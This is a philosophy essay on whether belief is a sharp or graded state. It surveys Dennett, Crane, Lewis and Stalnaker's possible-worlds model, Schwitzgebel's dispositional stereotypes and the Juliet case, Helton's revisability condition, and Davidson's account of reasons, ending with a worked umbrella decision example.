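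Dennett argued in *Real Patterns* (1991) that a pattern in data is real if the data can be described more briefly than by recording it point by point, whether or not anyone has noticed the pattern. Suppose a screen shows several hundred dots arranged in black and white bars, with a few dots the wrong colour. Describing the bars and listing the exceptions takes far less space than recording every dot. Dennett thought that talk of beliefs and desires picks out patterns of this kind in behaviour. A neighbour who knows that a woman is thirsty and that she believes there is beer in the fridge can predict where she will go without knowing anything about her nerve cells.

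Observers can also see different patterns in the same dots. One might describe them as broad bars with many errors, and another as a more complicated arrangement with fewer errors, and the two descriptions might be equally useful. Dennett thought that there need then be no further fact about which pattern is the real one. Sam could be an example. Someone who thinks love has blinded him will treat the secret nomination as the exception, while someone who thinks he is pretending will find the deathbed thought harder to explain.

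### Whether conscious thoughts are any more definite

Crane and Farkas disagree with Dennett about consciousness. They hold that a person who judges something to be true commits herself to a proposition she understands, rather than acting as one more observer of her own behaviour, and that her judgement is more definite than the tendencies behind it. Majeed questions whether conscious judgements are more definite. He is sympathetic to the idea that unconscious beliefs are indeterminate, but argues that if they are, conscious thoughts probably are too.

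Majeed begins with a distinction from the philosopher William Child. A little girl uses "sister" for her own sisters but has not realised that other people can have sisters. There is a fact about her state of mind, but "she believes that Katy is her sister" is too crude a report of it. In other cases, two different combinations of beliefs and desires explain everything a person does equally well. One could still insist that the person really has one of them, even if no behaviour could show which. Majeed argues that to rule this out, Crane needs interpretationism, the view that to have a belief is to be a system whose behaviour is well explained by ascribing it. Crane rejects interpretationism for conscious thought, because interpreting is itself a mental act and cannot always depend on a further act of interpretation. This allows him to say that conscious thoughts are definite, but he still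 has to explain why they are.

Crane may not need interpretationism even for belief. His remark that there are too many facts about Sam makes Sam seem more like the little girl, whose state is real but hard to report. Lewis treats vague cases this way in *Reduction of Mind*. He says that when it is unclear whether a simple mental label applies, some subtler description definitely does. For example, it may be indeterminate whether you love someone, yet determinate that you are in an equivocal state that is hard to describe. On this account, the indeterminacy arises because our words are coarse, just as it can be unclear whether to call a pan of water simmering or boiling even though the state of the water is definite.

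Crane argues that conscious thoughts are more definite than beliefs, chiefly because people often put their thoughts into sentences. Majeed's main objection is that this supports Crane's view only if people literally think in words. If they do not, a sentence may be just another simplified model, and may conceal indeterminacy in a thought as easily as in a belief. Majeed finds little evidence that people do think in words. Introspection suggests that words come up during thinking, but this does not show that thoughts are made of them. Gilbert Harman gave examples of thinking that seem to involve no words, such as a mechanic trying to decide what is wrong with an engine, or a painter wondering whether to add a dab of paint at a particular spot.

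The Westminster Bridge example supports a stronger objection than the one Majeed makes. Alice, Bert and Carol can each consciously think, in English, "That is the British Parliament" and still differ in what they understand by "British" or "Parliament". Words may therefore settle which sentence a person accepts without settling exactly which proposition she accepts. Crane can still say that a conscious judgement settles something. If Sam finally tells himself that his son is not a great artist, he has chosen between two answers that his earlier conduct left open. This supports a difference of degree between belief and conscious thought, which, as Majeed recognises, is probably all that Crane claims.

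### How a worldview could represent anything

Peter Hankins, who discussed a draft of Crane's lecture on his blog Conscious Entities, liked the idea of a worldview but thought Crane was using a vague notion to explain a great deal that is hard to explain. He asked how an engineer would build a worldview into a robot if it does not consist of propositions. A neural network might work, and that would satisfy the engineer, but philosophers would still want to know how the network represented anything. Hankins suggested that Crane had set out to explain how beliefs are about the world, but had ended by assuming a worldview that already represents it.

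This is a fair complaint. Crane says that the worldview has the function of representing things as they are, and Crane and Farkas suggest that its history may be what makes it a representation, but neither paper develops the point. The list view must also explain representation, since something has to make a sentence in the head about beer or Balzac. It better explains why thoughts follow one another in a reasonable order. On this view, the mind applies rules to the parts of its inner sentences. Crane agrees with Fodor that mental processes resemble inferences but denies that this is a reason to believe in inner sentences. He does not say what else produces the resemblance.

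Hankins also wondered what dispositions could make up an abstract belief. The dog shows its belief by barking at the tree, but a philosopher who rejects nominalism, the view that there are no abstract objects such as numbers, seems disposed mainly to say or write "nominalism is false". That sounds like a belief with a proposition as its content, which is what Crane wanted to avoid. Crane could answer that a tendency to write a sentence does not require a copy of the sentence in the mind. Still, the philosopher's belief looks much more like an item on a list than the dog's does.

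### Belief as a map

A map represents many facts without listing them, and a worldview might represent the world in the same way. Frank Ramsey described beliefs as a map by which we steer, and Lewis took up the comparison. Margolis and Laurence (2002), in *Lewis's Strawman*, explain it with a map of California. Any piece of the map that shows San Francisco north of Los Angeles also shows how far apart they are and some of what lies around them, so no piece represents only that one fact. Lewis attributed content to a person's entire system of beliefs and desires, and he left open whether that system divides into smaller pieces with contents of their own.

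Lewis and Stalnaker made the idea exact with possible worlds, which are complete ways things might be. A proposition is the set of worlds in which it is true. A person's belief state is the set of worlds she has not ruled out, and she believes a proposition if it is true in all of them.

Suppose only three questions matter to Nadia: whether it is raining, whether the heating is on, and whether Tom is at home. Each has two possible answers, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible worlds. A proposition may include or leave out each of the eight, which makes 2<sup>8</sup> = 256 propositions. Nadia can hear rain and feel a warm radiator but doesn't know whether Tom is in, so she has ruled out all but two worlds, one with Tom at home and one without him.

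She believes every proposition that includes both of those worlds. A proposition can include or exclude each of the other six worlds, so there are 2<sup>6</sup> = 64 such propositions. One is that it is raining, and another is that either the heating is on or Tom is at home. She believes that 64 other propositions are false. The remaining 128, including the proposition that Tom is at home, are true in one of her two worlds and false in the other, so she has no view about them. These numbers depend only on how many of the eight worlds she leaves open.

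| Worlds left open | Propositions believed | Propositions rejected | No view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 1 | 254 |
| 4 | 16 | 16 | 224 |
| 2 | 64 | 64 | 128 |
| 1 | 128 | 128 | 0 |

Nadia is in a single state, and because of it one can truly say that she believes each of the 64 propositions. She doesn't have to store them as separate items. Her state may still be definite, since each of the eight worlds is either ruled out or not. So belief can be a map rather than a list without having the indeterminacy that Crane finds in Sam.

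The map view also explains how a person can change many beliefs at once. If Nadia sees that the rain has stopped, she replaces her two rainy worlds with two dry ones. She keeps only the 16 propositions that are true whenever the heating is on. She loses the other 48 and gains 48 new ones, although she has changed her mind only about the rain. If her beliefs were a list, she would have to find and revise the affected items.

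We can easily describe Alice and Carol in these terms too. They leave different worlds open, but the building across the river is the British Parliament in all of them. Stalnaker (2004), in *Lewis on Intentionality*, counts it as a virtue of Lewis's account that it allows a whole state to represent the world in this way. But he thinks Lewis's theory of how words get their meaning also introduces a more harmful dependence on the whole, because it makes even a simple statement such as "Aristotle was fond of dogs" refer implicitly to everything the speaker accepts. If that were right, Alice and Carol could hardly ever believe exactly the same thing.

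Margolis and Laurence object that maps cannot represent everything that people believe. No feature of a map corresponds to the belief that sugar would dissolve if you put it in this coffee, or that Sam believes Cathy said that Dave hoped she would win. Maps also have trouble representing beliefs that something is not the case. These are good objections to maps on paper. Sets of worlds can handle "not" easily, because the worlds in which it is not raining are all the worlds except those in which it is. Beliefs about other people's beliefs need worlds that differ in what people think, and beliefs about what would happen need a way to compare worlds for similarity, which both Lewis and Stalnaker worked out. But a set of worlds specifies only what somebody believes, not how her brain represents it, so it gives Hankins's engineer little to build.

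They also argue that a person who understands "San Francisco is north of Los Angeles" must have a thought with just that content, so thoughts cannot be like maps. A defender of the map view can agree that a judgement sometimes has a single proposition as content, but deny that the standing belief behind it does.

### Believing everything that follows, and how fragments help

A serious problem for the map view is that it implies that anyone who believes a proposition also believes everything that follows from it, because the consequences are true in every world where the proposition is true. This matters little for three facts about a house, but it is absurd for mathematics. The theorems of arithmetic are true in every possible world, so they are all the same proposition, the set of all worlds, and everybody believes it. Crane takes this to show that sets of worlds model some features of belief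 well and others poorly, rather than to refute the view. Someone who thinks propositions are only models can give that answer more easily than someone who thinks a belief state really is a set of worlds.

Contradictory beliefs also cause trouble. Lewis's beliefs about Nassau Street and the railway could not all be true, so no possible world fits them all. Every proposition is then trivially true in all the worlds that fit, and Lewis would have believed everything. In *Logic for Equivocators* (1982) he suggested instead that his beliefs had broken into fragments, each consistent, and that different fragments guided him in different situations.

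Stalnaker used the same idea to explain how people can learn something just by thinking. Suppose that on another morning Nadia believes, from knowing Tom's habits, that if the heating is on, he is at home. This rules out two of the eight worlds, and a fragment that leaves six open contains four propositions. In a separate fragment she believes that the heating is on, which leaves four worlds open and gives her 16 propositions. The two fragments share only the trivial proposition that is true in all eight worlds, so she believes 19 in all, and "Tom is at home" is not among them. When she puts the fragments together, only two worlds remain open, and she believes 64 propositions. She has gained 45 beliefs, including that Tom is at home, without any new information.

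Fragments deal well with Lewis's contradiction and with conclusions that people fail to draw. They could also represent Price's churchgoer, with one fragment for Sundays and another for the rest of the week. They do not help with arithmetic, because every theorem is true in all the worlds of every fragment. Stalnaker answered that a student who doubts a theorem is really unsure which proposition the sentence expresses. This is believable for a student who has misread the symbols, but less so for a mathematician who understands them perfectly and is looking for a proof.

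A defender of fragments also has to say how many there are and when each is in force. If she can add a new one whenever somebody fails to draw a conclusion, the theory will fit any behaviour. If each fragment contains little more than one proposition, she is close to having a list again. The borders between fragments also may not be sharp. Nadia might put her two fragments together as soon as she feels the radiator, or only when somebody asks whether Tom is in, or only after a friend has talked her through it. If she would realise at once that Tom is at home, she fairly clearly believes it, and if she would need the friend's help, she fairly clearly does not. The map view gives no definite answer for the cases in between.

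## Belief as a central state with belief-like states around it

Supporters of the region view think it is normal for people, like Nadia, to neither clearly believe something nor clearly fail to believe it. Schwitzgebel argued in *In-Between Believing* that neither credences nor stored representations describe such people well, and suggested that dispositions might do better. He developed this suggestion in detail a year later.

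### Matching a stereotype

*A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* starts from the stereotype, the cluster of properties that people associate with a thing. The stereotypical tiger has stripes and four legs, though a three-legged tiger is still a tiger. A dispositional stereotype is a cluster of dispositions. The stereotype of a hot-tempered man, for example, includes getting angry at small provocations and cooling off slowly after a fight. Schwitzgebel thinks that being hot-tempered is nothing more than fitting that stereotype, and he treats belief the same way.

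Someone who believes there is beer in her fridge will tend to say so if asked, look there when she wants one and offer one to a thirsty guest. Schwitzgebel calls these behavioural dispositions. She will also tend to feel surprised if she opens the door and finds none, which he calls a phenomenal disposition because it concerns conscious experience. She has cognitive dispositions too, such as a readiness to conclude that there is beer in the house. Anyone with all the dispositions in the stereotype for this belief has it, and anyone with none of them lacks it. Between these extremes, the more of the dispositions she has, and the more central they are to the stereotype, the more accurate it is to say that she believes it. No single disposition is necessary or sufficient. Even inner assent is not enough, because people sometimes assent to sentences they don't really understand.

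A person can fail to act on a belief and still hold it. Joe may believe there is beer in his fridge but be so stingy that he tells his guest there is none. Schwitzgebel excuses this, because once the guest has gone Joe will behave like anyone else who believes he has beer. Darrell Rowbottom (2007), in *«In-Between Believing» and Degrees of Belief*, gave another example, based on Ryle's skater. A man skates warily and shudders at the thin ice, but warns nobody because he would love to see someone fall through. He has only some of the dispositions on Ryle's list, yet he is quite sure that the ice is thin. Rowbottom acknowledged that Schwitzgebel could excuse the man's silence. But Schwitzgebel has no firm rule for telling an excusable exception from a real gap in someone's dispositions. He relies on practised judgement, as he thinks scientists do when they decide whether an exception threatens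 a generalisation. People who disagree about what somebody believes may therefore also disagree about what to excuse.

Which dispositions matter depends partly on why we are asking. Ellen studied Spanish at school and will agree that all Spanish nouns ending in "a" are feminine, yet she correctly uses *anarquista* as masculine when the anarchist is a man. We can fairly say that she believes the rule if we want to know which side she would take in an argument about grammar, but saying so would be misleading if we want to know whether she will make embarrassing mistakes in conversation. Her state of mind is the same in both cases. Schwitzgebel thinks that once we have described her dispositions fully, there is no further fact about what she really believes.

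### What Juliet believes

Schwitzgebel's best-known example is Juliet, a white American philosophy professor. She has studied the research on race and intelligence, finds the case for equality compelling, and defends it sincerely and often. But on the first day of term, the black students never look bright to her. An insightful comment surprises her more from a black student than from a white or Asian one, even though her black students make such comments just as often. This affects how she grades and runs discussions. She may know this about herself and try to correct it, but her efforts sometimes make her patronising.

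Schwitzgebel thinks it is not quite right to say either that Juliet believes the races are intellectually equal or that she doesn't. She affirms their equality in public and in private, and blatant racism shocks her, but she lacks many of the expectations and spontaneous reactions that usually go with the belief.

The best short answer can vary with the question even when Juliet's dispositions stay the same. Suppose the stereotype consisted of ten dispositions, four to do with argument and reflection, which Juliet has, and six to do with her reactions to people, which she lacks. She would match 40 per cent of it. Someone choosing speakers for a debate might give the first four triple weight, which raises Juliet's score to 12 out of 18, or 67 per cent. A black student deciding whether to take Juliet's class might instead triple the other six, which lowers her score to 4 out of 22, or 18 per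 cent.

The dispositions in a real stereotype are hard to count. Rowbottom asked whether their number is finite and, if it isn't, what a proportion of them could mean. Even with a finite list, the proportion would depend on how we divided the dispositions. If we split "affirms equality" into affirming it in print, in lectures and at dinner, Juliet's score would rise although she had not become any more egalitarian. Crane complained that nobody can count the beliefs on a list, and a similar complaint applies to dispositions. Schwitzgebel can reply that rough comparisons are enough for ordinary purposes, as they are when people call someone hot-tempered, but he can't offer the proportion as a measurement.

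Several philosophers are more definite about what people like Juliet believe. Aaron Zimmerman and Tamar Gendler would say that she believes in equality. On their account, belief belongs to the part of the mind that responds to evidence and argument, and her unthinking reactions come from something else, which Gendler calls alief. Schwitzgebel replies that habits respond to evidence too. When he starts using a new car park, he soon heads the right way when he leaves the office, sometimes without thinking about it. He also cites Ashby Plant and colleagues (2009), who reported that implicit prejudice against black people fell dramatically after extended exposure to Barack Obama's presidential campaign. Juliet's considered judgement, meanwhile, may owe a good deal to her liberal politics, and she might be slow to abandon it if the evidence turned against it. These examples make it hard to claim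 that only judgements respond to evidence, but they do not show that habits respond equally well. A large difference of degree might be enough for Gendler's account.

David Hunter would attribute to Juliet the belief she rejects. He compares such people with a smoker who wants a cigarette and wishes she didn't. Schwitzgebel admits that if he had to choose, he would lean this way, because Juliet's students have to live with her everyday conduct and her reflective moments are rare. But Hunter's answer leaves out what she concludes when she thinks most carefully. Brie Gertler's approach would give Juliet both beliefs. Schwitzgebel finds this confusing unless we add in what respects she does and doesn't act like an egalitarian, and he doubts that saying she believes both helps once we have added this.

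Rowbottom instead argues that a person's credence changes with the situation. *In-Between Believing* gives the example of Antonio, who feels certain in some circumstances that God exists and just as certain in others that God doesn't. Rowbottom objects that strength of feeling is a poor guide to credence, citing Ramsey's point that nobody feels strongly about what they take for granted. If Antonio would also bet differently in different moods, Rowbottom would say that his credence is unstable. Juliet's credence in equality might similarly be high in a debate and low in front of a new class.

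Schwitzgebel asks what Juliet believes while she mows the lawn, thinking about neither race nor her students. Rowbottom could answer that she still tends to be confident in one situation and doubtful in the other, but he would then be describing her by her dispositions, much as Schwitzgebel does. Rowbottom would have more trouble explaining what happens when Juliet grades a black student's essay on intellectual equality. She undervalues the essay while agreeing with its conclusion, and a single credence cannot be high and low at the same time.

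Someone who thinks beliefs form a list could say that Juliet believes the races are equal in general and, separately, has a false belief about how good this student is. People often fail to notice that their particular opinions conflict with their general ones. This explains a few unfair grades well, but it is less convincing if she underestimates the intelligence of almost every black person she judges, because people normally expect someone who believes a generalisation to apply it to at least some of the cases it covers.

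### Several ways to fall short of belief

A person's state can resemble belief in some respects and differ from it in others. The table describes typical cases, and individuals vary.

| State | Response to evidence | Guidance of action | Use in inference | Felt assent | Independence from desire |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary belief | Usually changes when good evidence goes against it | Guides many kinds of action | Serves as a premise in most reasoning | Full assent when the question comes up | Usually high |
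| Hunch | Changes easily | Guides cheap or reversible actions | Serves as a tentative premise | An inclination to agree | Often high |
| Wishful thinking | Accepts good news faster than bad | Often guides action as a belief does | Serves as a premise, though the person may avoid unwelcome conclusions | Often full assent | Low |
| Fantasy | Can survive complete knowledge that it is false | Guides play and daydreaming | Supports conclusions within the story | None to its truth | Often low |
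| Self-deception | Evidence affects feelings and conduct more than what the person admits | Words and actions pull apart | Works in some trains of thought and not in others | Assent to the more comfortable claim | Low |

A hunch differs from an ordinary belief mainly in strength. If Joe only suspects that there is beer in the fridge, he will tell his guest he will have a look, and he will not be very surprised to find none. He might put his confidence at 0.75. As he becomes more confident, he will hesitate less, rely more on the idea in his reasoning and be more surprised if he is wrong. There is no obvious point at which the hunch becomes a different kind of state.

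Wishful thinking differs from ordinary belief in its cause. In *The Revisability View of Belief*, Grace Helton describes a parent who, out of affection, goes on maintaining that her daughter did not steal cigarettes from a shop, despite evidence that she did. The parent may still be completely confident, defend her daughter to the shopkeeper and conclude that the police have made a mistake. On Schwitzgebel's account, belief depends only on what a state disposes a person to do, think and feel from now on, so her view can count as a full belief whatever caused it. Helton also allows that a belief can have a thoroughly irrational origin. The parent's love therefore disqualifies her view as a belief only if it also changes how the view works, for example by making her unable to learn from evidence.

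In self-deception, some of a person's dispositions fit a belief while others fit its opposite. Helton imagines a man who suspects that his husband is having an affair but cannot admit it to himself. He sincerely says that his husband is faithful, but he is sad when his husband calls to say he will be working late again, and he asks more questions than usual. Helton describes him as believing that his husband is cheating. Schwitzgebel would say that he, like the mother whose son comes home with red eyes, does not quite believe either claim. The man agrees with "he is faithful" more firmly than someone with a hunch would, but his behavior is less consistent. It makes little sense to ask whether self-deception or a hunch is closer to belief until we decide how to weigh assent against conduct.

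### Belief and imagination

A fantasy can have the same content as a belief, so the two must differ in attitude or in something else about the person's state of mind. In one of Helton's examples, a woman bored by a philosophy talk imagines that she rules Sweden. She has excellent evidence that she doesn't, but this gives her no reason to revise her thought, because she isn't taking it to be true. If she believed that she ruled Sweden, the same evidence would be a reason to change her mind.

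Imagination can still guide behaviour. Helton borrows an example from David Velleman, who thinks that when somebody pretends to be an elephant, the pretence itself makes her wave an imaginary trunk and walk clumsily. Imagination also supports inference. A geometry student who wants to prove that no triangle has four sides may suppose that one does, without believing it, and use that supposition as a premise to derive a contradiction.

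A common way to distinguish imagination from belief is by its limited influence on what a person does. The woman who pretends to be an elephant will still eat her supper rather than ask for hay. In *Believe It or Not*, J. Robert Thompson (2016) uses this idea when he describes pretence and imagination as states that the mind can quarantine from practical reasoning. The quarantine can fail, though, as it did when Price's boy with the fur rug reached the dark passage. If the boy still says that the bear is pretend but will not walk past it, he has some of the dispositions of a believer and some of those of a child at play.

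According to a summary on PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, Peter Langland-Hassan explains pretend play, hypothetical reasoning and people's understanding of fiction in terms of more basic states, such as beliefs and desires, rather than a separate attitude of imagination. On this view, the woman who pretends to be an elephant might believe that elephants walk slowly and want to move as one would. Her fantasy would then be made up partly of ordinary beliefs about other things, rather than being a weaker or stranger version of the belief that she is an elephant. This would leave fewer attitudes to explain, but it would also mean that a fantasy and a belief can look similar in the table while being far apart in the structure of the mind.

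### Whether a belief has to be revisable

Helton distinguishes belief from similar states more sharply. She holds that a mental state is a belief only if it can change rationally in response to any sufficiently strong contrary evidence that the person has. The change must happen because of the evidence, in the direction the evidence supports and by a suitable route. If someone who believes there are no aliens reads that the government has captured one, falls off her chair in shock and loses her belief because she hits her head, she has not revised it rationally. Helton does not require that people be able to change their beliefs at will, or even notice the change.

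Helton argues that when strong evidence contradicts a belief, the person has at least some obligation to revise it. Other evidence may outweigh that obligation without removing it. She adds that rationality cannot require people to do what they are psychologically incapable of. For example, a two-month-old baby has no obligation to spot a badly drawn human body, and someone who reads no Mandarin has no obligation to notice that a Mandarin text contradicts its English translation. Helton concludes that people must be able to revise all of their beliefs.

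Helton's condition allows for stubborn beliefs, because a state can be revisable even if it never changes. She compares this with a glass in thick padding, which is still fragile even though the padding protects it. Strong emotion or lack of attention may protect a belief in a similar way. In an experiment by Christina Schwind and colleagues (2012), people read short descriptions of eight arguments about using medicine to improve healthy people's abilities, and then chose one to read in full. They tended to choose an argument on their own side, and their views barely shifted. When the researchers encouraged people to read an opposing argument, people's views became more moderate, so those views had been capable of changing all along.

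Helton accepts a more surprising consequence. She imagines a woman who has learnt from good evidence that the local farmers' market is on Fridays. A brain lesion then leaves her unable to revise this one view. Her friends tell her that the market has moved to Sundays, and she sees the flyers, but she still turns up every Friday and tells anyone who asks that Friday is market day. According to Helton, she no longer believes that the market is on Fridays. Helton says the same of some religious convictions, if they are completely incapable of responding to evidence.

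Helton defends this verdict by arguing that none of the features that make the woman look like a believer is enough for belief. Pretence can guide action, a self-deceived person can sincerely assert something he doesn't believe, and a supposition can serve as a premise. But these are three different states, while the woman acts on her view, sincerely asserts it and reasons from it, all at once and in everyday life. Helton's examples don't show that a state with all three features could fail to be a belief. One could also deny that the woman's inability to change her mind cancels her obligation to do so, just as a debtor who has lost all his money still has to repay his debt. Helton would answer that it would be better if the woman changed her mind, but that rationality doesn't require it.

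Her line may also be less sharp than it appears. To test whether a state is revisable, we hold the person's psychological mechanisms fixed and ask whether strong evidence would change the state in any situation compatible with them. In the shoplifting example, Helton says the parent's view is a belief if her feelings merely protect it, but not if positive feelings about her child are an essential part of it. Some cases may lie between these. Revisability is also only a necessary condition for belief, so it doesn't settle what Juliet believes. Her judgement can presumably change in response to evidence and, if Plant and colleagues are right, so can her reactions.

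Pascal Engel (2018), in *The Doxastic Zoo*, uses a different test to separate belief and related attitudes from other states. He asks whether a state has correctness conditions, meaning conditions under which it is correct or mistaken. A belief, for example, is mistaken if its content is false. Engel argues that most of belief's "strange bedfellows", such as phobias, biases and in-between believings, have no such conditions. The test works well for the daydream about ruling Sweden, which is not a mistake although its content is false. It is harder to apply to hunches and wishful thoughts, which do seem mistaken when they turn out to be false. They may have correctness conditions as belief does, even if they are not clear cases of belief.

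### Whether new kinds of state would help

A theorist can also keep belief sharply defined by assigning the awkward cases to other kinds of state, as Gendler does with alief. Thompson thinks philosophers have done this too quickly. We can already explain conflicts between what people do and what they say by calling them irrational or by saying that their beliefs are fragmented. He argues that anyone who proposes a new kind of state should first show that the existing kinds cannot explain the behaviour.

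Thompson thinks these existing kinds are more varied than the newer literature suggests. He puts acts of judging and accepting at the top, since they are closest to what people say and must meet the highest standards of evidence. Explicit beliefs, which people can report at once, come next, followed by implicit beliefs, which they haven't put into words but could, and tacit beliefs, which they could fairly easily infer from the others. The lowest level consists of what Stephen Stich called subdoxastic states, which help produce beliefs but which the person can't consciously access or use freely in reasoning. Thompson can use these categories to describe Juliet as judging that the races are equal while holding an implicit standing belief that they are not. He thinks this conflict is not mysterious enough to require a new kind of state. If it were, he argues, other puzzling behaviour would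 be an equally good reason to add many more.

This is a reasonable warning against inventing a state for every puzzle, but it doesn't remove the vagueness. In Thompson's own classification, explicit beliefs connect with a person's other beliefs "to a high degree" and implicit ones "to some degree", and implicit beliefs are only "somewhat poised" for verbal report. A belief could move gradually from one category to the other, so the boundary between them is still unclear.

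Neil Van Leeuwen, in *The Trinity and the Light Switch*, describes a difference between beliefs that may be harder to accommodate. He can explain why he flips a switch by saying that he believes it is connected to the light. He grew up in the Christian Reformed Church, and to belong to it he had to believe that God is triune, or three persons in one. People may cite the belief about the switch to explain an action, and the belief about God to explain who belongs to a group. These different uses don't establish that there are two kinds of state, because people can cite a single belief for several purposes. For example, a person may cite a belief about a medicine both to explain why he takes it and to show that he trusts his doctor. The case for two kinds would be stronger if beliefs that mark membership regularly formed, changed and affected behaviour differently from beliefs about switches.

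### Telling degree from kind

If a hunch differs from a belief only in degree, more evidence should gradually turn the hunch into a belief. This seems true of Joe, who checks less and relies more on there being beer in the fridge as his confidence grows. If a fantasy differs from a belief in kind, making it stronger as a fantasy should not turn it into a belief. That also seems right, because the woman at the talk can imagine her Swedish coronation in ever greater detail without coming any closer to thinking she is queen.

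Intermediate cases alone cannot show that the difference is one of degree. Lions and tigers sometimes produce hybrids in captivity, but they are still different kinds of animal, because hybrids are rare and the features that distinguish the two species go together. For belief, we would similarly need to know whether people's dispositions mostly fall into a few tight clusters or are spread fairly evenly between them. Philosophers' examples don't answer this, because they are chosen for being unusual. Schwitzgebel accepts that the stereotypes are useful only because people who have some of the dispositions in one usually have many of the others. If most people were like Ellen or Juliet, there would be little point in talking about belief at all.

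Psychologists could also try to change Juliet's judgement and her reactions separately. Suppose that arguments changed only what she said, and working with brilliant black colleagues changed only how she graded. This would be good evidence that two mechanisms are at work, but it would not show that one produces belief and the other something else. People's balance depends on both their eyes and their inner ears, and either can fail without the other, but balance is still a single thing that comes in degrees.

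Helton and Schwitzgebel disagree partly about what a theory of belief is for. Helton assumes that beliefs, like calcium atoms, Joshua trees and wind currents, exist whether or not anyone recognises them, so a theory may have to overrule what people ordinarily say. Schwitzgebel thinks there are only more and less useful ways to classify minds. In *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief*, he argues for a use of "belief" that demands matching behaviour. A father who says that his children's happiness matters more than their grades should ask whether signs of their emotional health generally cheer him more than a good school report does. If they don't, it is not quite right to say that he fully has the belief he professes. Schwitzgebel's argument gives people a good reason to examine their own conduct, but someone who agrees with it could still hold that the father has a definite belief and fails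 to live up to it. Helton's realism also doesn't require beliefs to have sharp boundaries, since a wind current exists whether or not anyone notices it, even though there may be no exact place where it stops and still air begins.

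## The objection that belief must make action reasonable

People usually ask what someone believes to understand something she has done. A belief helps because it shows why the action made sense to her. Wishes and fantasies don't seem to help in the same way. If no sharp line separates belief from these states, as the region view holds, saying that someone believes something may tell us less about why she acted.

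### How a belief makes sense of an action

The best-known account of such explanations is by the American philosopher Donald Davidson. "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), the first essay in his *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001), argues that a reason for an action has two parts. One is a favourable attitude towards actions of some kind, such as a desire, a principle or a passing whim. The other is a belief that the action is of that kind. For example, a man flips a switch because he wants the light on and believes that flipping the switch will turn it on. He also unknowingly alerts a prowler that he is home. Davidson counts this as one action with several descriptions. The man's reason makes sense of it as turning on the light but not as alerting the prowler, because he had no idea that anyone was outside.

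Neither a belief nor a desire is enough by itself to make an action reasonable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a person who believes it will rain takes an umbrella only if she also believes it will keep her dry and doesn't want to get wet.

Davidson said that a reason of this kind rationalises the action. The reason only has to show that, from the agent's point of view, there was something to be said for what she did. It need not show that the action was wise or that the belief was true. If I tread on your toes because I think you trod on mine, my belief explains what I did even if you never touched me. A man may have a lifelong urge to drink a can of paint without ever thinking it worth doing. If he finally drinks one, the urge still shows what attracted him.

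A reason must also cause the action. A man may want to lose weight and believe that exercise will help, yet go to the gym only because his friends do. He has a reason to exercise, but it isn't why he exercises. Davidson thought that only a causal connection could explain the difference. According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, many philosophers in 1963 were convinced that reasons could not cause anything, and Davidson was mainly responsible for changing this. *Reasons for Action* (2011) objects that his answer has made it hard to see where the agent's own reasons fit into the explanation, and proposes a more minimal account that still includes them.

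Causing an action is not enough either. Davidson imagined a climber who is holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would do it. This belief and desire unnerve him so much that his grip loosens. They would have made sense of letting go on purpose, but he did not let go on purpose. Davidson concluded that a belief and a desire must cause an action in the right way, perhaps through a process of reasoning, and he despaired of saying exactly what the right way is.

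### An objection built from Davidson's account

Davidson wrote before Schwitzgebel and Crane, and did not direct his paper against any view like theirs. He also wrote before Robert Matthews, whose title gives the region view a helpful image. In Matthews's *Belief and belief's penumbra* (2013), a penumbra is the half-shadow around a full shadow. Davidson never put forward the following argument, but it is easy to build from his account:

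1. A belief, together with a desire, shows what there was to be said for an action from the agent's point of view.
2. A wish or a fantasy can influence what someone does, but it cannot take the place of the belief in such an explanation.
3. On the region view, belief shades off into wishful thinking and fantasy, with no boundary between them.
4. If belief shades off into states that cannot do this work, then learning that someone believes something no longer tells us that her state can do it.
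5. The region view therefore gives up what the concept of belief is for.

The philosopher Lisa Bortolotti came close to this objection in a 2009 book on delusions. Tumulty (2011), in *Delusions and Not-Quite-Beliefs*, reports that Bortolotti considered a "sliding scale" of belief and rejected it on practical grounds. If people can partly believe things, it becomes harder to answer yes or no to whether they acted intentionally, and ethical judgements often depend on the answer. Tumulty replies that if we only want easy answers, we could decide that every in-between state is enough for intentional action, or that none is. But the answers would then reflect our decision more than the person's reasons.

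The fourth step is the weakest, because a concept can be useful for picking out things that do a job even if it has no exact boundary. A knife dulls gradually, with no exact point at which it stops being sharp, but a cook who asks for a sharp knife still gets one that cuts. The objection succeeds only if states near the edge of belief either fail to make action reasonable or do so in a way that undermines the explanation of the action. A simple decision can test this.

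### An umbrella, a hunch and a wish

Ines is deciding whether to take an umbrella when she leaves the house. She rates the nuisance of carrying it at 1, whether or not it rains, and the nuisance of getting wet at 10. If the chance of rain is *p*, leaving the umbrella at home gives her an average nuisance of 10 × *p*, so carrying it is the better choice when the chance of rain is above 0.1.

Suppose she looks at the clouds and has a hunch that it might rain. She would put the chance at 0.3. She doesn't believe that it will rain, and at even odds she would bet on a dry day. But leaving the umbrella has an expected loss of 3, while carrying it has a loss of 1, so her hunch makes it reasonable to carry it.

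Now suppose that wanting a dry walk lowers her estimate to 0.05, although the clouds look the same. She then expects an average loss of only 0.5 from leaving the umbrella, so she leaves it. If 0.3 was the right estimate for those clouds, her wish has made her choice worse by 2 on average.

Her wish also makes the same desire count twice. Her dislike of getting wet is already in the calculation, as the 10, and is a reason to carry the umbrella. If it also lowers her estimate of the chance of rain, it makes her less likely to carry it. If she is wearing a suede coat and getting wet would be a loss of 20, she should carry the umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above 0.05. But if having more to lose makes her wish more strongly for dry weather, and her estimate falls to 0.02, the expected loss from leaving the umbrella seems to be only 0.4, so she takes less care of the suede coat than she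 would have taken of a cheap one.

Decision theory assumes that a person's desires don't alter her expectations. Davidson describes how Frank Ramsey worked out both a person's confidence and her values from her choices, although every choice depends on both. If she doesn't care whether she gets a prize when an event happens or when it doesn't, she must think the two equally likely. Ramsey could use such an event to measure how much she values other things, and then use those values to measure how confident she is of other propositions. The method works only if her desires and expectations influence her choices separately, and in wishful thinking her desires alter her expectations.

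Even so, wishful thinking does not fit the second premise of the objection very well. At the door, Ines thinks rain is very unlikely and doesn't want to carry an umbrella for nothing. From her point of view there is something to be said for leaving it behind, which is all Davidson requires of a reason. Her estimate is badly founded, but it affects her decision in the same way a well-founded one would.

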